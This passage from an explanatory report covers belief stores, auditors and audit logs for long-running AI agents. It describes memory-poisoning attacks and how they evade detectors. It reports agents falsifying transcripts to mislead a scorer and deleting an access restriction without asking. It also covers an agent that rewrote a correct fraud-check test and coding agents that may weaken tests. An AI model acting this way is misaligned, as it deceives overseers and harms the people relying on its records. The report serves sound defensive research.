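PoS scored highest in every row. The gains were largest where the transcript-based agent was weak, as with Qwen3.7-Plus on ALFWorld. GLM-5.3 completed 125 of the 134 tasks there without PoS, and five more with it. In the longest LOCA-Bench cases, with 256,000 tokens of environment description, PoS beat the best alternative by 11 to 16 points, or 8 to 12 cases out of 75.

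Summarising the history was not reliably better than keeping all of it. With Qwen3.7-Plus on LOCA-Bench, PACE scored 17.33%, compared with 43.62% for the raw transcript. The original summarising methods might have done better, because Luo and colleagues had to adapt them. They left out the training that ACON uses to improve its summaries, and they rebuilt PACE from its published description because they couldn't access its code.

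### What the missing check shows

Removing the consistency check lowered the score in every row, by up to 14.93 points. On LOCA-Bench, two of the unchecked versions scored lower than the raw transcript, one with Kimi-K3 (67.43% against 69.71%) and one with GLM-5.3 (62.67% against 62.86%).

The unchecked store did worse than the transcript in two of the twelve rows, but this doesn't show that an unchecked store is worse than no store. The differences amount to 12 cases and one case out of 525, and all the cases are variations on 15 tasks, so both could easily be due to chance. In the other ten rows, the unchecked version beat the transcript, by up to 15.53 points. On LOCA-Bench, however, it ranged from 2.28 points worse than the transcript to 0.95 points better, while full PoS beat the transcript by between 4.58 and 12.76 points. This suggests that for this kind of task, the store may have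 little advantage unless something checks its updates.

The version without the check still had stall recovery, so even this comparison doesn't test a plain unchecked store. Stall recovery reads the agent's beliefs, so errors in those beliefs could have triggered false alarms or hidden real stalls. Luo and colleagues don't report a version with both parts removed. The check also had the model review the evidence an extra time after each action. A useful control would have the model do a general review with the same number of tokens, without asking it to find inconsistencies. Luo and colleagues also report no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary.

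### Why audits help less with diagnosis

An auditor can open a spreadsheet and check whether a formula works. In diagnosis, progress is mostly a change in how likely different explanations are, and there may be nothing finished to inspect until the agent submits its answer. For the slow inventory service, an auditor could confirm that the logs contain slow requests and signs of memory clearing, but not that one caused the other. LongHorizon-Harness can therefore verify the observations while the explanation the agent needs remains uncertain.

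Luo and colleagues' results for LongHorizon-Harness are consistent with this. Across the three models, its average gain over the raw transcript was 5.1 points on the two practical benchmarks and 1.0 point on the two diagnostic ones. With Qwen3.7-Plus on RCA-100, it found the faulty component more often than the transcript-based agent did (75.73% against 68.93%), but it got both the component and the type of fault right only 26.21% of the time, against 24.27%. Query limits may have contributed to the smaller gain on the diagnostic benchmarks, because the auditor's queries counted towards the same limit as the executor's, and ClinDiag allowed only 30 per case.

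PoS stores uncertain explanations with their confidence scores, which suits diagnosis better. Its gain with Qwen3.7-Plus on RCA-100 came entirely from identifying the type of fault more often, since it found the faulty component slightly less often than the transcript-based agent did. The consistency check did little for medical diagnosis. Removing it reduced the number of correct diagnoses by only two to four across the 604 ClinDiag cases, while removing stall recovery reduced it by 16 to 24. A wrong diagnosis can be consistent with everything the agent has recorded. Luo and colleagues found that in many of the failed medical cases the agent had obtained the right information but lacked the knowledge to interpret it, and neither the consistency check nor stall recovery can supply that knowledge.

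### Checkers that share the agent's mistakes

In the database example, suppose the backup tool reports success but the file is corrupt. The Belief Sentinel would find no problem, because it compares the belief that the backup succeeded with the observations so far, and the success message supports that belief. An auditor with access to the server could discover the corruption by running a checksum test. A program that runs the test after every backup would catch it without relying on a model's judgement about when to run it.

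A checker that brings no new evidence can repeat the agent's error. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't fix this, because the model made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. A better method was to turn the answer into one specific visual question, have a fresh model call answer it without seeing the original answer, and use the result to decide whether to accept the original. These were small models working with images, so the rates probably don't apply to the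 strongest text-based agents.

Larger models also make the same mistake repeatedly. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was still wrong 34% of the time. In their worked example, three versions of a financial report all give revenue in dollars, but the source file gives it in euros. Because the reports agree on the currency, a checker has to read the source file to find the error.

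The system uses the same model as the agent to test such claims against the source files. Given ten attempts, it scored an average of 6.4 points higher across five benchmarks than a single attempt by Opus. When the checker only had to choose the best of the ten attempts, a version with the same files and tools but no set procedure achieved about half the gain, so access to the files alone doesn't explain the improvement.

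Using a different model as the checker might catch errors that the agent's own model misses, but the two models' mistakes wouldn't be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger models tend to make internally coherent mistakes, which checkers accept more often. So improving the agent could make its remaining errors harder to catch.

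An auditor's accuracy also depends on what it is given to read. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) asked a model to find the step at which a defect had entered a simulated supply chain. With one of the two models used for the chain's agents, when no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases from the agents' reports, compared with 60.3% from the original documents. Deleting the field for each agent's suspected origin raised the 4.1% to 45.2%. But when an agent had named the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness also reads the executor's report, which helps it find the right files but may influence its verdict. Ma and colleagues didn't test an auditor that saw only the contract and the environment.

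Inspecting the environment doesn't help if the checker has misunderstood the task. On Terminal-Bench tasks that used a text-retrieval package called mteb, the agent succeeded in one of six trials with LongHorizon-Harness and three of six without it. Ma and colleagues explain that the conditions for success in tasks like these can be partly hidden, so misreading them can produce "a confidently verified wrong answer". *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes the opposite error on an mteb task, where a checker rejected correct work because no tool output displayed the required version number. A stronger model found other evidence of the version, but both models still sometimes misread requirements or took them too literally.

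### Cost and independent tests

On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens per case as the transcript-based agent, about 1.8 million compared with 356,000. The part that chooses actions used 21% fewer tokens because it didn't have to read the growing history, but maintaining the beliefs took about 697,000 tokens and the Sentinel took another 822,000. Removing the consistency check reduced total token use by 35.6% and lowered accuracy from 38.83% to 31.07%.

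Luo and colleagues didn't compare the methods using equal numbers of tokens. With the tokens used in one PoS run, the transcript-based agent could attempt each case five times, and a checker could then choose among the answers. In Zhang, Han and colleagues' tests, which used different tasks, taking a majority vote among attempts brought only modest gains.

Extra tokens can't explain all of the results for LongHorizon-Harness. On Terminal-Bench, it did better while using fewer tokens. On 17 game-related tasks from WeaveBench, Claude Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.680 to 0.809 with the harness, while its token use fell from 16.5 million to 11.1 million per task. Qwen 3.7-Plus also improved on these tasks, but its token use rose from 10.7 million to 34.3 million per task. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stronger model needed fewer rounds of correction. If so, checking could take fewer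 tokens as models improve.

Luo and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test of LongHorizon-Harness when they included it as a rival method in their experiments. It beat the raw transcript in nine of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model, which is some support for the design, although most of the gains were much smaller than on WeaveBench. Both teams include researchers from Alibaba, so they aren't fully independent. PoS appeared only in October 2026, and all of its published results seem to come from its own designers.

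Chen and colleagues think the most consequential open measurement problem in research on long tasks is separating the harness's contribution from the model's own ability. For checked stores, a good experiment would give one model the same store and a fixed number of tokens in every condition. It would compare using the spare tokens to have the model check its own updates, inspect the environment, or make further attempts at the task.

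## Do agents act on what their records say?

A store can be accurate and easy to read and still not explain what the agent does. Suppose the database agent's store lists the backup as corrupt, and the agent leaves the old server alone. The entry may be the reason. But the failed checksum is also in the transcript, so the agent might have done the same without the entry. The operator needs to know which one the agent relied on, because if it works from the transcript, correcting the store won't change what it does.

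### Three arrangements

In a bottleneck design such as ABBEL, the model chooses its action from the record alone. *PABU* (2026) describes another bottleneck design, in which one model learns both to update a written record and to act on it. Many other agents, including Murphy's forecasting agent by default, give the model both the record and the transcript. In a third arrangement, the model writes the record as a report, either after acting or in a separate call, and the call that chooses the action doesn't include it.

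A record accounts fully for an action only if the action doesn't depend on anything else in the history. With a for the action, b for the record and h for the history, the condition is

$$P(a \mid b, h) = P(a \mid b)$$

A bottleneck design meets this condition automatically, because the model can't read h. The consistency measure that Chattopadhayay and Halder used checks a narrow version of the condition, for pairs of histories that lead to the same probabilities. If the transcript is also in the input, only a test can show whether the condition holds. A report doesn't guarantee the condition, although it may still predict the action well.

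An agent that ignored its record and acted at random would still meet the condition. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) therefore also requires stated beliefs to be "action-guiding", meaning that the agent's choices shift systematically as the beliefs change.

### Changing one entry

The direct test of both requirements is to change one thing in the input and see what happens to the action:

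1. Save the exact input for one decision.
2. Run the model on it many times and count how often it chooses each action.
3. Change one entry, leave everything else the same, and repeat.
4. Compare the change in behaviour with what the new entry implies.
5. Restore the entry, change the matching line of the transcript instead, and repeat.

The table shows invented results for the planned wipe. The entry and the transcript each record the checksum test as either passed or failed, and the percentages are how often the agent wipes the server.

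| Entry | Transcript | Bottleneck | Record beside transcript | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Passed | Failed | 96% | 40% | 4% |
| Failed | Passed | 4% | 60% | 96% |
| Failed | Failed | 4% | 4% | 4% |

When the entry and the transcript both show a pass, the agent with both sources wipes in 96% of runs. Changing only the entry to "failed" lowers that rate by 36 points, to 60%, while changing only the transcript lowers it by 56 points, to 40%. This agent uses its record but relies more on the transcript. With 100 runs per row, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about five points, so detecting smaller effects would take more runs.

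All three agents behave identically in the first and last rows. An evaluator who watched only ordinary runs, where the record and the transcript agree, couldn't tell them apart.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore an edited entry. If the store shows a pass but the tool's output shows a failure, a careful agent should stop and investigate. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which source has priority, and should state the choice in the agent's instructions.

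### Edited checklists and traces

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 open-weight models. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements as true or false, then calculates a score from those marks. Somov and colleagues flipped marks, left the student's answer unchanged and asked for the score again. They chose tasks in which a simple program can calculate the correct result from the intermediate record, so each edit had only one correct outcome.

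| Task | What they edited | Result matched the record before the edit | Result matched the record after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false marks | 63% | 58% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% |
| Checking statements against a table | A database query | 29% | 48% |
| Predicting a program's output | A value in a step-by-step trace | 46% | 30% |

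(The percentages are averages of the 12 models' scores.)

Somov and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, which counts a case only if the result matched both before and after the edit. On this measure, average scores fell by around 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. The measure probably overstates the problem, because errors unrelated to the edit also lower the score. A model that made such errors in 15% of its answers would match both times only about 72% of the time, down 13 points from 85%, even if it treated edited records exactly like its own.

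The largest model, Qwen3-235B, failed most clearly. When it predicted a program's output, its answers matched its own trace 74% of the time but the edited trace only 17%. It didn't need the trace because it could read the program and calculate the output directly. In the grading task, where the score comes from adding up the marks, its answers matched the record 83% of the time both before and after the edit. This suggests that a model is more likely to bypass a record when it can get the answer another way, which a transcript often makes possible.

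Telling the model to trust the record had mixed results. With a prompt that described the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", Qwen3-8B's strict score rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Having the model pass the record to a program that calculated the result worked better. Across eight models, this reduced the gap between the ordinary and strict scores to below three points in most cases. Similarly, an agent's harness can suspend a plan step whose precondition has failed, instead of leaving the decision to the model.

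These were single questions with the models' built-in reasoning switched off, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

### Edited memories

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that learn from earlier tasks. They used four agent designs, 13 models and nine sets of tasks. Some of the agents' memories were full transcripts of past successes, and others were short lessons drawn from past runs. Zhao and colleagues emptied the memories, corrupted them, or replaced them with irrelevant text.

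Tampering with the full transcripts clearly lowered success on most tasks, but tampering with the short lessons usually made little difference. In a design that provided only lessons, removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, yet replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings such as "%$#&" had almost no effect. The agents evidently did better with some text there, whatever it contained. A developer who compared the agent only with and without its memory would have wrongly concluded that it was using the lessons.

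Agents may be more likely to act on a store of current beliefs than on these lessons. Many of the lessons were vague, which Zhao and colleagues give as one reason the agents ignored them. A current belief can be specific, such as a port number that the agent can't supply from general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also mostly measured task success, which can stay the same even if an edit changes some of the agent's actions.

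An agent can also read too much into a note. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a note left over from deleting a scratch file led Claude Opus 4.7 to remove, without asking, a step that restricted access to stored data. It removed the step in all ten runs with the note, which let every reader on the account open confidential case files. In another example, notes from earlier work led Claude Sonnet 5 to rewrite a correct test of a fraud check. It did so with all six notes, and in none of 12 sessions without memory. These are selected cases, but they show why a test should check that the action changes in the way the entry implies, not just that it changes.

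The effect of an edit can also depend on when the agent reads it. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) describes a design that inserts a helpful, misleading or unrelated note at the first step, at every step, or only after the first few actions. It then tracks whether the agent's action changes, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent recovers from a harmful change. *Project Ariadne* (2026) similarly replaces one reasoning step and reruns the agent from that point. A developer could also run such tests while the agent is working. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that tests whether each candidate memory improves the answer and rejects those with harmful or unstable effects.

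### Written plans

Most evidence on plans comes from experiments that give agents different plans or no plan. Mehta and Datta's replay pairing also removed a plan, but it measured the model's hidden states instead of its actions. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with four models and eight variations of a plan. The standard plan helped agents fix more software problems, and periodic reminders made them depart from it less. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, which suggests that they respond to a plan's content, not just its presence.

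*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls a mismatch between plan and action the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". In its proposed remedy, the model declares what kind of plan the task needs, such as a fixed sequence or a search. Ordinary software then sends the task to a matching program, and a verifier checks that execution keeps the plan's structure. As in the grading task, software handles part of the step from record to action.

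### Stated beliefs and choices

In a larger group of studies, researchers ask a model what it believes and then, separately, what it would do. The model doesn't read its stated belief when it chooses, so these studies test its reports of belief rather than a belief store.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probability of future events and then had them bet at the market's odds. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market's odds imply 50%, the model should bet on the event. No model bet in the direction of its stated belief more than 79% of the time. In many tests, the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than with them. The models were fairly consistent from one betting task to another, so their bets weren't purely random. The seven models, including GPT-4o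 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

Yamin and colleagues tested whether a stated probability contains everything that the model's decision reveals about the outcome. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to be ill much more often than the other 80, the diagnosis must have used information missing from the stated probability. With p for the stated probability and θ for the true outcome, a sufficient report satisfies

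$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

which means that once p is known, the action provides no further information about θ. This is narrower than the condition for a complete record, because it only concerns information that predicts the outcome.

All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed the test, but to different degrees. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. With one clear exception, choices generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests wouldn't prove that a report is honest, because a capable model could deliberately misreport its beliefs.

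More recent results are better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 judgements or decisions on each of 500 cases in medicine, social science and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. They estimated a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. This worked well for the most capable models, which included versions of GPT-5.6. For the best of them, one stated probability predicted over 90% as well as an estimate from all the other answers. Weaker models were more affected by wording. For example, many needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was framed as a bet with equivalent payoffs.

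Smolin and Wilder also found a problem with asking for a belief in a separate call. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. A separate call may therefore produce a different belief from the one behind the agent's action, even with the same model and facts.

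*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides some evidence of how strongly a belief affects a model that reads it before acting. When researchers put a broad positive or negative belief in the prompt, choices shifted towards it in all ten models, by 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points with the most effective prompt, though many choices stayed the same.

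### Evidence from written reasoning

There is more research on the reasoning that models write before they answer than on belief and plan stores. In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and found that when models changed their answers to match a hint, they usually didn't mention it in their reasoning. Those models are now old, but newer ones aren't necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was less monitorable, meaning that it helps a reader less in detecting what the model is doing.

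Reasoning that leaves out a cause can still affect the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a small maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled before it, typically 523 tokens earlier. But when they copied partial reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move followed the copied text, so the reasoning did influence the move.

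They also estimated how far each move fell short of the best move given the model's beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here q is the estimated belief about the current situation s, T(s, a) is the situation that follows move a, and g is the value the model seems to place on a situation. If the best move has an expected value of 0.8 and the chosen one 0.5, R is the difference, 0.3. Across 3,194 decisions, the average R was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 with it. These figures depend on rough estimates. After reasoning, the estimate of g predicted only 45% of the model's moves on new cases, while guessing among four moves would get 25%. Three examples provide simpler evidence. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway.

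Two of these findings probably apply to stores. A record can affect an action while leaving out another cause of it, and a model can form a preference before any text shows it. But with a store, unlike with ordinary reasoning, a person or program can check an entry before the agent acts on it, the entry can outlast the step, and the harness can remove the transcript or enforce a precondition itself. Copying reasoning also differs somewhat from editing an entry, because partial reasoning may already point towards a particular move, while an entry such as "checksum failed" only describes the situation.

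### Why a bottleneck still leaves gaps

A bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the model interprets the record as a person would. The operator might read "old server no longer needed" as a comment on the shop's traffic, while the agent takes it as permission to wipe the server.

The record also doesn't contain everything that influences a choice. Suppose a coding agent's record lists three failing tests and the goal of making them pass. The agent could repair the code or weaken the tests, consistent with that record, and the model's training affects which it chooses. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that, without an explicit plan, coding agents fell back on workflows learned in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. A bottleneck can't reveal these habits, because they are in the model's weights.

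Small differences in a record's phrasing may also carry information that a reader overlooks, because the same model usually writes the record and acts on it. The model might write "the backup succeeded" after a clean report and "the backup has succeeded" after a report with warnings, then act more cautiously on the second. This could happen even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. One way to check is to have another program reword the entries without changing their meaning. If the agent wipes the server in 96% of runs with the original wording and 70% with the new wording, the wording affected its behavior.

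Information can also bypass the record through the agent's tools. An agent that can write files could leave itself a note and read it later, so the harness would have to control those files as well.

### LAMB

A bottleneck can be unreadable. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written record with learned vectors (lists of numbers). Suppose an agent is looking for a laptop and has ruled out the dresser, but not the bed, the drawer or the shelf. LAMB is designed to hold the shared evidence in one vector and the competing possibilities in eight others, each with a weight. The model receives all this as a prefix the size of 12 tokens, along with the goal, the latest observation, the last action and the available actions.

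After each action, LAMB compares how well the possibilities had predicted the result:

$$\epsilon_i = \ell_i - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_j$$

Here K is the number of possibilities, and ℓ_i is the logarithm of the probability of the observed result under possibility i. If there are two possibilities, and the result had a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second, their scores are about +0.69 and −0.69. A trained network then uses the scores to update the vectors and their weights. This resembles the correction step of a Bayes filter, except that the update is learned, not exact.

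With an eight-billion-parameter model, LAMB completed 92.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and 83.5% in ScienceWorld, the simulation of school science. PABU, which keeps a written record, completed 86.5% and 61.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, with the full history and no special training, completed 97.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, although Ding and colleagues write that LAMB outperformed leading commercial models.

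LAMB used 98.65% fewer input tokens per ALFWorld task than the same base model with its full history and no task-specific training. Part of this reduction came from finishing in about 14 steps on average instead of 41. LAMB used about 20% fewer input tokens than PABU, whose record is also short.

The drawback is that nobody can read the vectors or correct an entry in them. Ding and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify from the shared vector which of four observations the agent had made earlier. The probes were right 98% of the time even eight steps later. But a probe can identify only what it was trained to identify, and its accuracy doesn't show that the agent uses the information. A version of LAMB retrained without the prefix still completed 82% of ALFWorld tasks within 50 steps, compared with 95.5% for the full system, so many tasks evidently didn't require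 the stored beliefs.

### The case for an imperfect record

A readable record can be useful even if it doesn't explain every action. If an entry lists the backup as successful and the operator knows it failed, the operator can catch the error before the wipe, whether the agent would have acted on that entry or on the same error elsewhere in its input. To find the error in LAMB's vectors, the operator would need a probe for that particular fact.

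A correct record is weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because the agent may act on something other than the record. But the harness can still use the record to block the wipe, however the model interprets it.

Correcting an entry is less certain to work than finding the error. In most of Somov and colleagues' comparisons, models followed edits that introduced a mistake more reliably than edits that repaired one. So after an operator corrects an entry, the harness should check that the agent's next action fits the correction before running that action.

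## How can an auditor rely on the records?

An auditor can rely on a store only if she can tell who wrote each entry, confirm that nobody has altered it since, and check the important entries against outside evidence, because an unaltered entry can still be false. Software can do most of the first two jobs, but the third usually requires a new test or a person.

Entries go wrong in several ways. In the database example, the backup tool might report success for a corrupt file, and the agent would unknowingly record a false result. A document might contain a hidden instruction that the agent mistakes for the operator's. An attacker might plant a harmless-looking statement that affects the agent only in a later session. The agent might also falsify the record of its own actions.

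Agents have already falsified their own records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the transcripts, and their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed, always on a small scale. They wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers.

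### How one bad input lasts

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an agent's long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. An instruction on a web page normally affects an agent only while the page is in its context window. But if the agent saves the instruction, the harness may supply it again in every later session, without the rest of the page, which might have made a reader suspicious. The agent may also draw conclusions from the instruction, and these can remain after someone deletes the original entry.

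Some agents reinforce the error themselves. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turn completed tasks into reusable procedures. If a procedure containing a planted step runs without an error message, the agent treats the run as evidence that the whole procedure works and may build later versions around that step.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases in which a document, email or other outside source contained planted content. Both agents used the model gpt-oss-120b.

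| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that put the harmful content into memory | 34% | 67% |
| Share of those that influenced a later session | 17% | 65% |

About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES appear to have succeeded at both stages, based on multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. Because the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the memory design. HERMES saves information more freely and puts its memory into the model's input at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. So when the harness always shows a store to the model, the store becomes useful as a belief store but also more exposed to poisoning.

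Newer models are vulnerable too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested the public versions of ChatGPT (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using attacks that had already worked in its experiments. Both stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. Whether the memory had any effect depended heavily on what the user asked next. In the wider experiments, when the later request was closely related to the planted content, 3% to 74% of attacks succeeded from start to finish, depending on the model and the kind of task. At most 5% succeeded when the request was unrelated.

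Success rates also depend on the test conditions. A 2025 attack that used only ordinary queries to the agent reportedly planted its entries more than 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the tests largely used idealised settings. Dash and colleagues also simplified their tests for email, Slack and web pages by giving the agent the planted text as a labelled block instead of having it fetch the text with a tool.

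### Screening new entries

The obvious defence is to check each entry before storing it. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), research on such defences has focused on attackers with direct access to the agent or its memory and neglected content that arrives through the agent's tools.

Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors designed to find malicious instructions in an agent's input. The best one, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit instructions or other visible patterns, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting this detector to memory poisoning didn't help. A false statement about company policy contains no suspicious wording, so a detector that reads only the text has little evidence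 to use.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MemPoison* why even a good check on each entry misses some attacks. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,227 cases. In some cases, the harm was split across several entries. One entry might record that the shop has a second backup server, and another might give its address. Each is plausible alone, but together they could lead the agent to send customer data to an attacker. In other cases, the entry had no effect until a particular situation arose, such as the end-of-month report. The table shows how often the planted content changed the agent's response as the attacker wanted.

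| Planted content | No defence | Consistency check on each entry | Several defences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful entry | 45% | 5% | 4% |
| Harm split across entries | 52% | 23% | 12% |
| One entry that stays dormant | 77% | 28% | 14% |
| All cases | 63% | 20% | 11% |

The combined defences lowered accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%. They still let through about one attack in nine, which is a lot for an agent that reads thousands of documents.

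Gao and colleagues also found that withholding the planted entries from the model corrected between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses, depending on the type of attack. So an auditor who can identify the bad entries can usually undo their effect on the agent's answers. Finding them is harder and requires a record of how each entry got into the store.

### Event logs

An event log lists every change to the store in order. The harness can add to the log but can't edit or remove anything in it. The current store is the result of applying all the changes from the beginning:

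$$S_n = f(S_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Here S_n is the store after event n, e_n is the event, and f is the program that applies it. For the planned wipe, the log might read:

| Event | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Add B1 (the backup succeeded) |
| 2 | 09:01 | Add B2 (the agent may wipe the old server) |
| 3 | 09:02 | Add P1 (wipe the old server) |
| 4 | 09:05 | Add B3 (the checksum failed), retract B1, mark B2 as unsupported, suspend P1 |

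To find out what the store contained at 09:03, the auditor starts with an empty store and applies the first three events. The resulting store records the backup as good and the wipe as pending.

The log has to contain the changes themselves, such as the exact text of B2. If it contained only "the model updated its beliefs", the auditor would have to run the model again and might get different beliefs. The auditor also needs the version of f in use at the time, because a later version might handle a failed checksum differently.

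An event log is a poor memory for the agent itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which, after earlier facts had reversed, agents that read an append-only memory did worse than agents with no memory. Revoking the contradicted entries prevented this.

### Hash chains

Someone with access to the log could still open the file and change event 4 from "failed" to "passed". A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, calculates each event's hash from the previous hash, the event's number and its contents:

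$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i)$$

H is the hash function, and the double bars mean joining the pieces. If someone edits event 4, its recalculated hash no longer matches the stored one, and replacing the stored hash breaks the link to event 5. A program can recalculate the chain from the start and report the first mismatch. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that combines this check with simple filters that let an auditor list, for example, every approval to deploy a model in a given setting.

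An attacker who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate every later hash so that the chain shows no mismatches. To catch this, the operator has to keep a recent hash somewhere the attacker can't change, such as write-once storage or another organisation's server. The rewritten chain then won't match that copy.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these layers by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The system also groups events into batches and computes one combined hash per batch.

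| Tampering detected | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Giving different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone detected every change except those to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

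The protection adds very little overhead. Recording an event took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their outside copies on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They recommend this for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a trusted third party, and consider write-once storage enough for internal audits. In either case, an attacker who took over the machine could still rewrite events recorded since the last outside copy. With one event per second and a copy after every 100 events, that would be up to the last 100 seconds of records.

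Tamper evidence doesn't establish that a record is true. If the backup tool falsely reported success at 02:00, an intact chain shows only that nobody has changed the report since the harness recorded it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their recorder can't guarantee a complete record, because an action that bypasses it leaves no event. They add that it can't guarantee the truth of anything written after an attacker takes over the machine.

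### Write permissions and provenance checks

Separate write permissions limit the damage from a bad input. If the agent can propose beliefs but can't change the main goals, an instruction in a web page could lead it to record a false belief but couldn't replace the operator's goal. Permissions could also vary by source, since Gao and colleagues found that planted content did more harm when it came from tools or other agents than from the user's messages.

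A false belief can do great harm even if the goals don't change. If an attacker plants the wrong address for the old server, the agent could follow the operator's plan exactly and wipe the wrong machine.

The permissions also have to cover every way of changing the store. An agent that can't change its goals through the official tool might still edit the goals file with an ordinary command. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks that all controlled which tools an agent could use but didn't check the details of each call by default. They wouldn't have distinguished editing a program from editing the goals file. Approvals need similar protection. If the agent crashes and restarts, it might use one approval to run the same command twice, so the harness should count the uses of each approval and store the count where the agent can't change it.

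A provenance check tests whether an entry came from the source named in its provenance field. The harness can do this by matching each supposed tool result to a call that it issued. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line of text evaded a simpler check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching results to calls prevented this evasion, but it can't detect when a genuine tool returns a false result.

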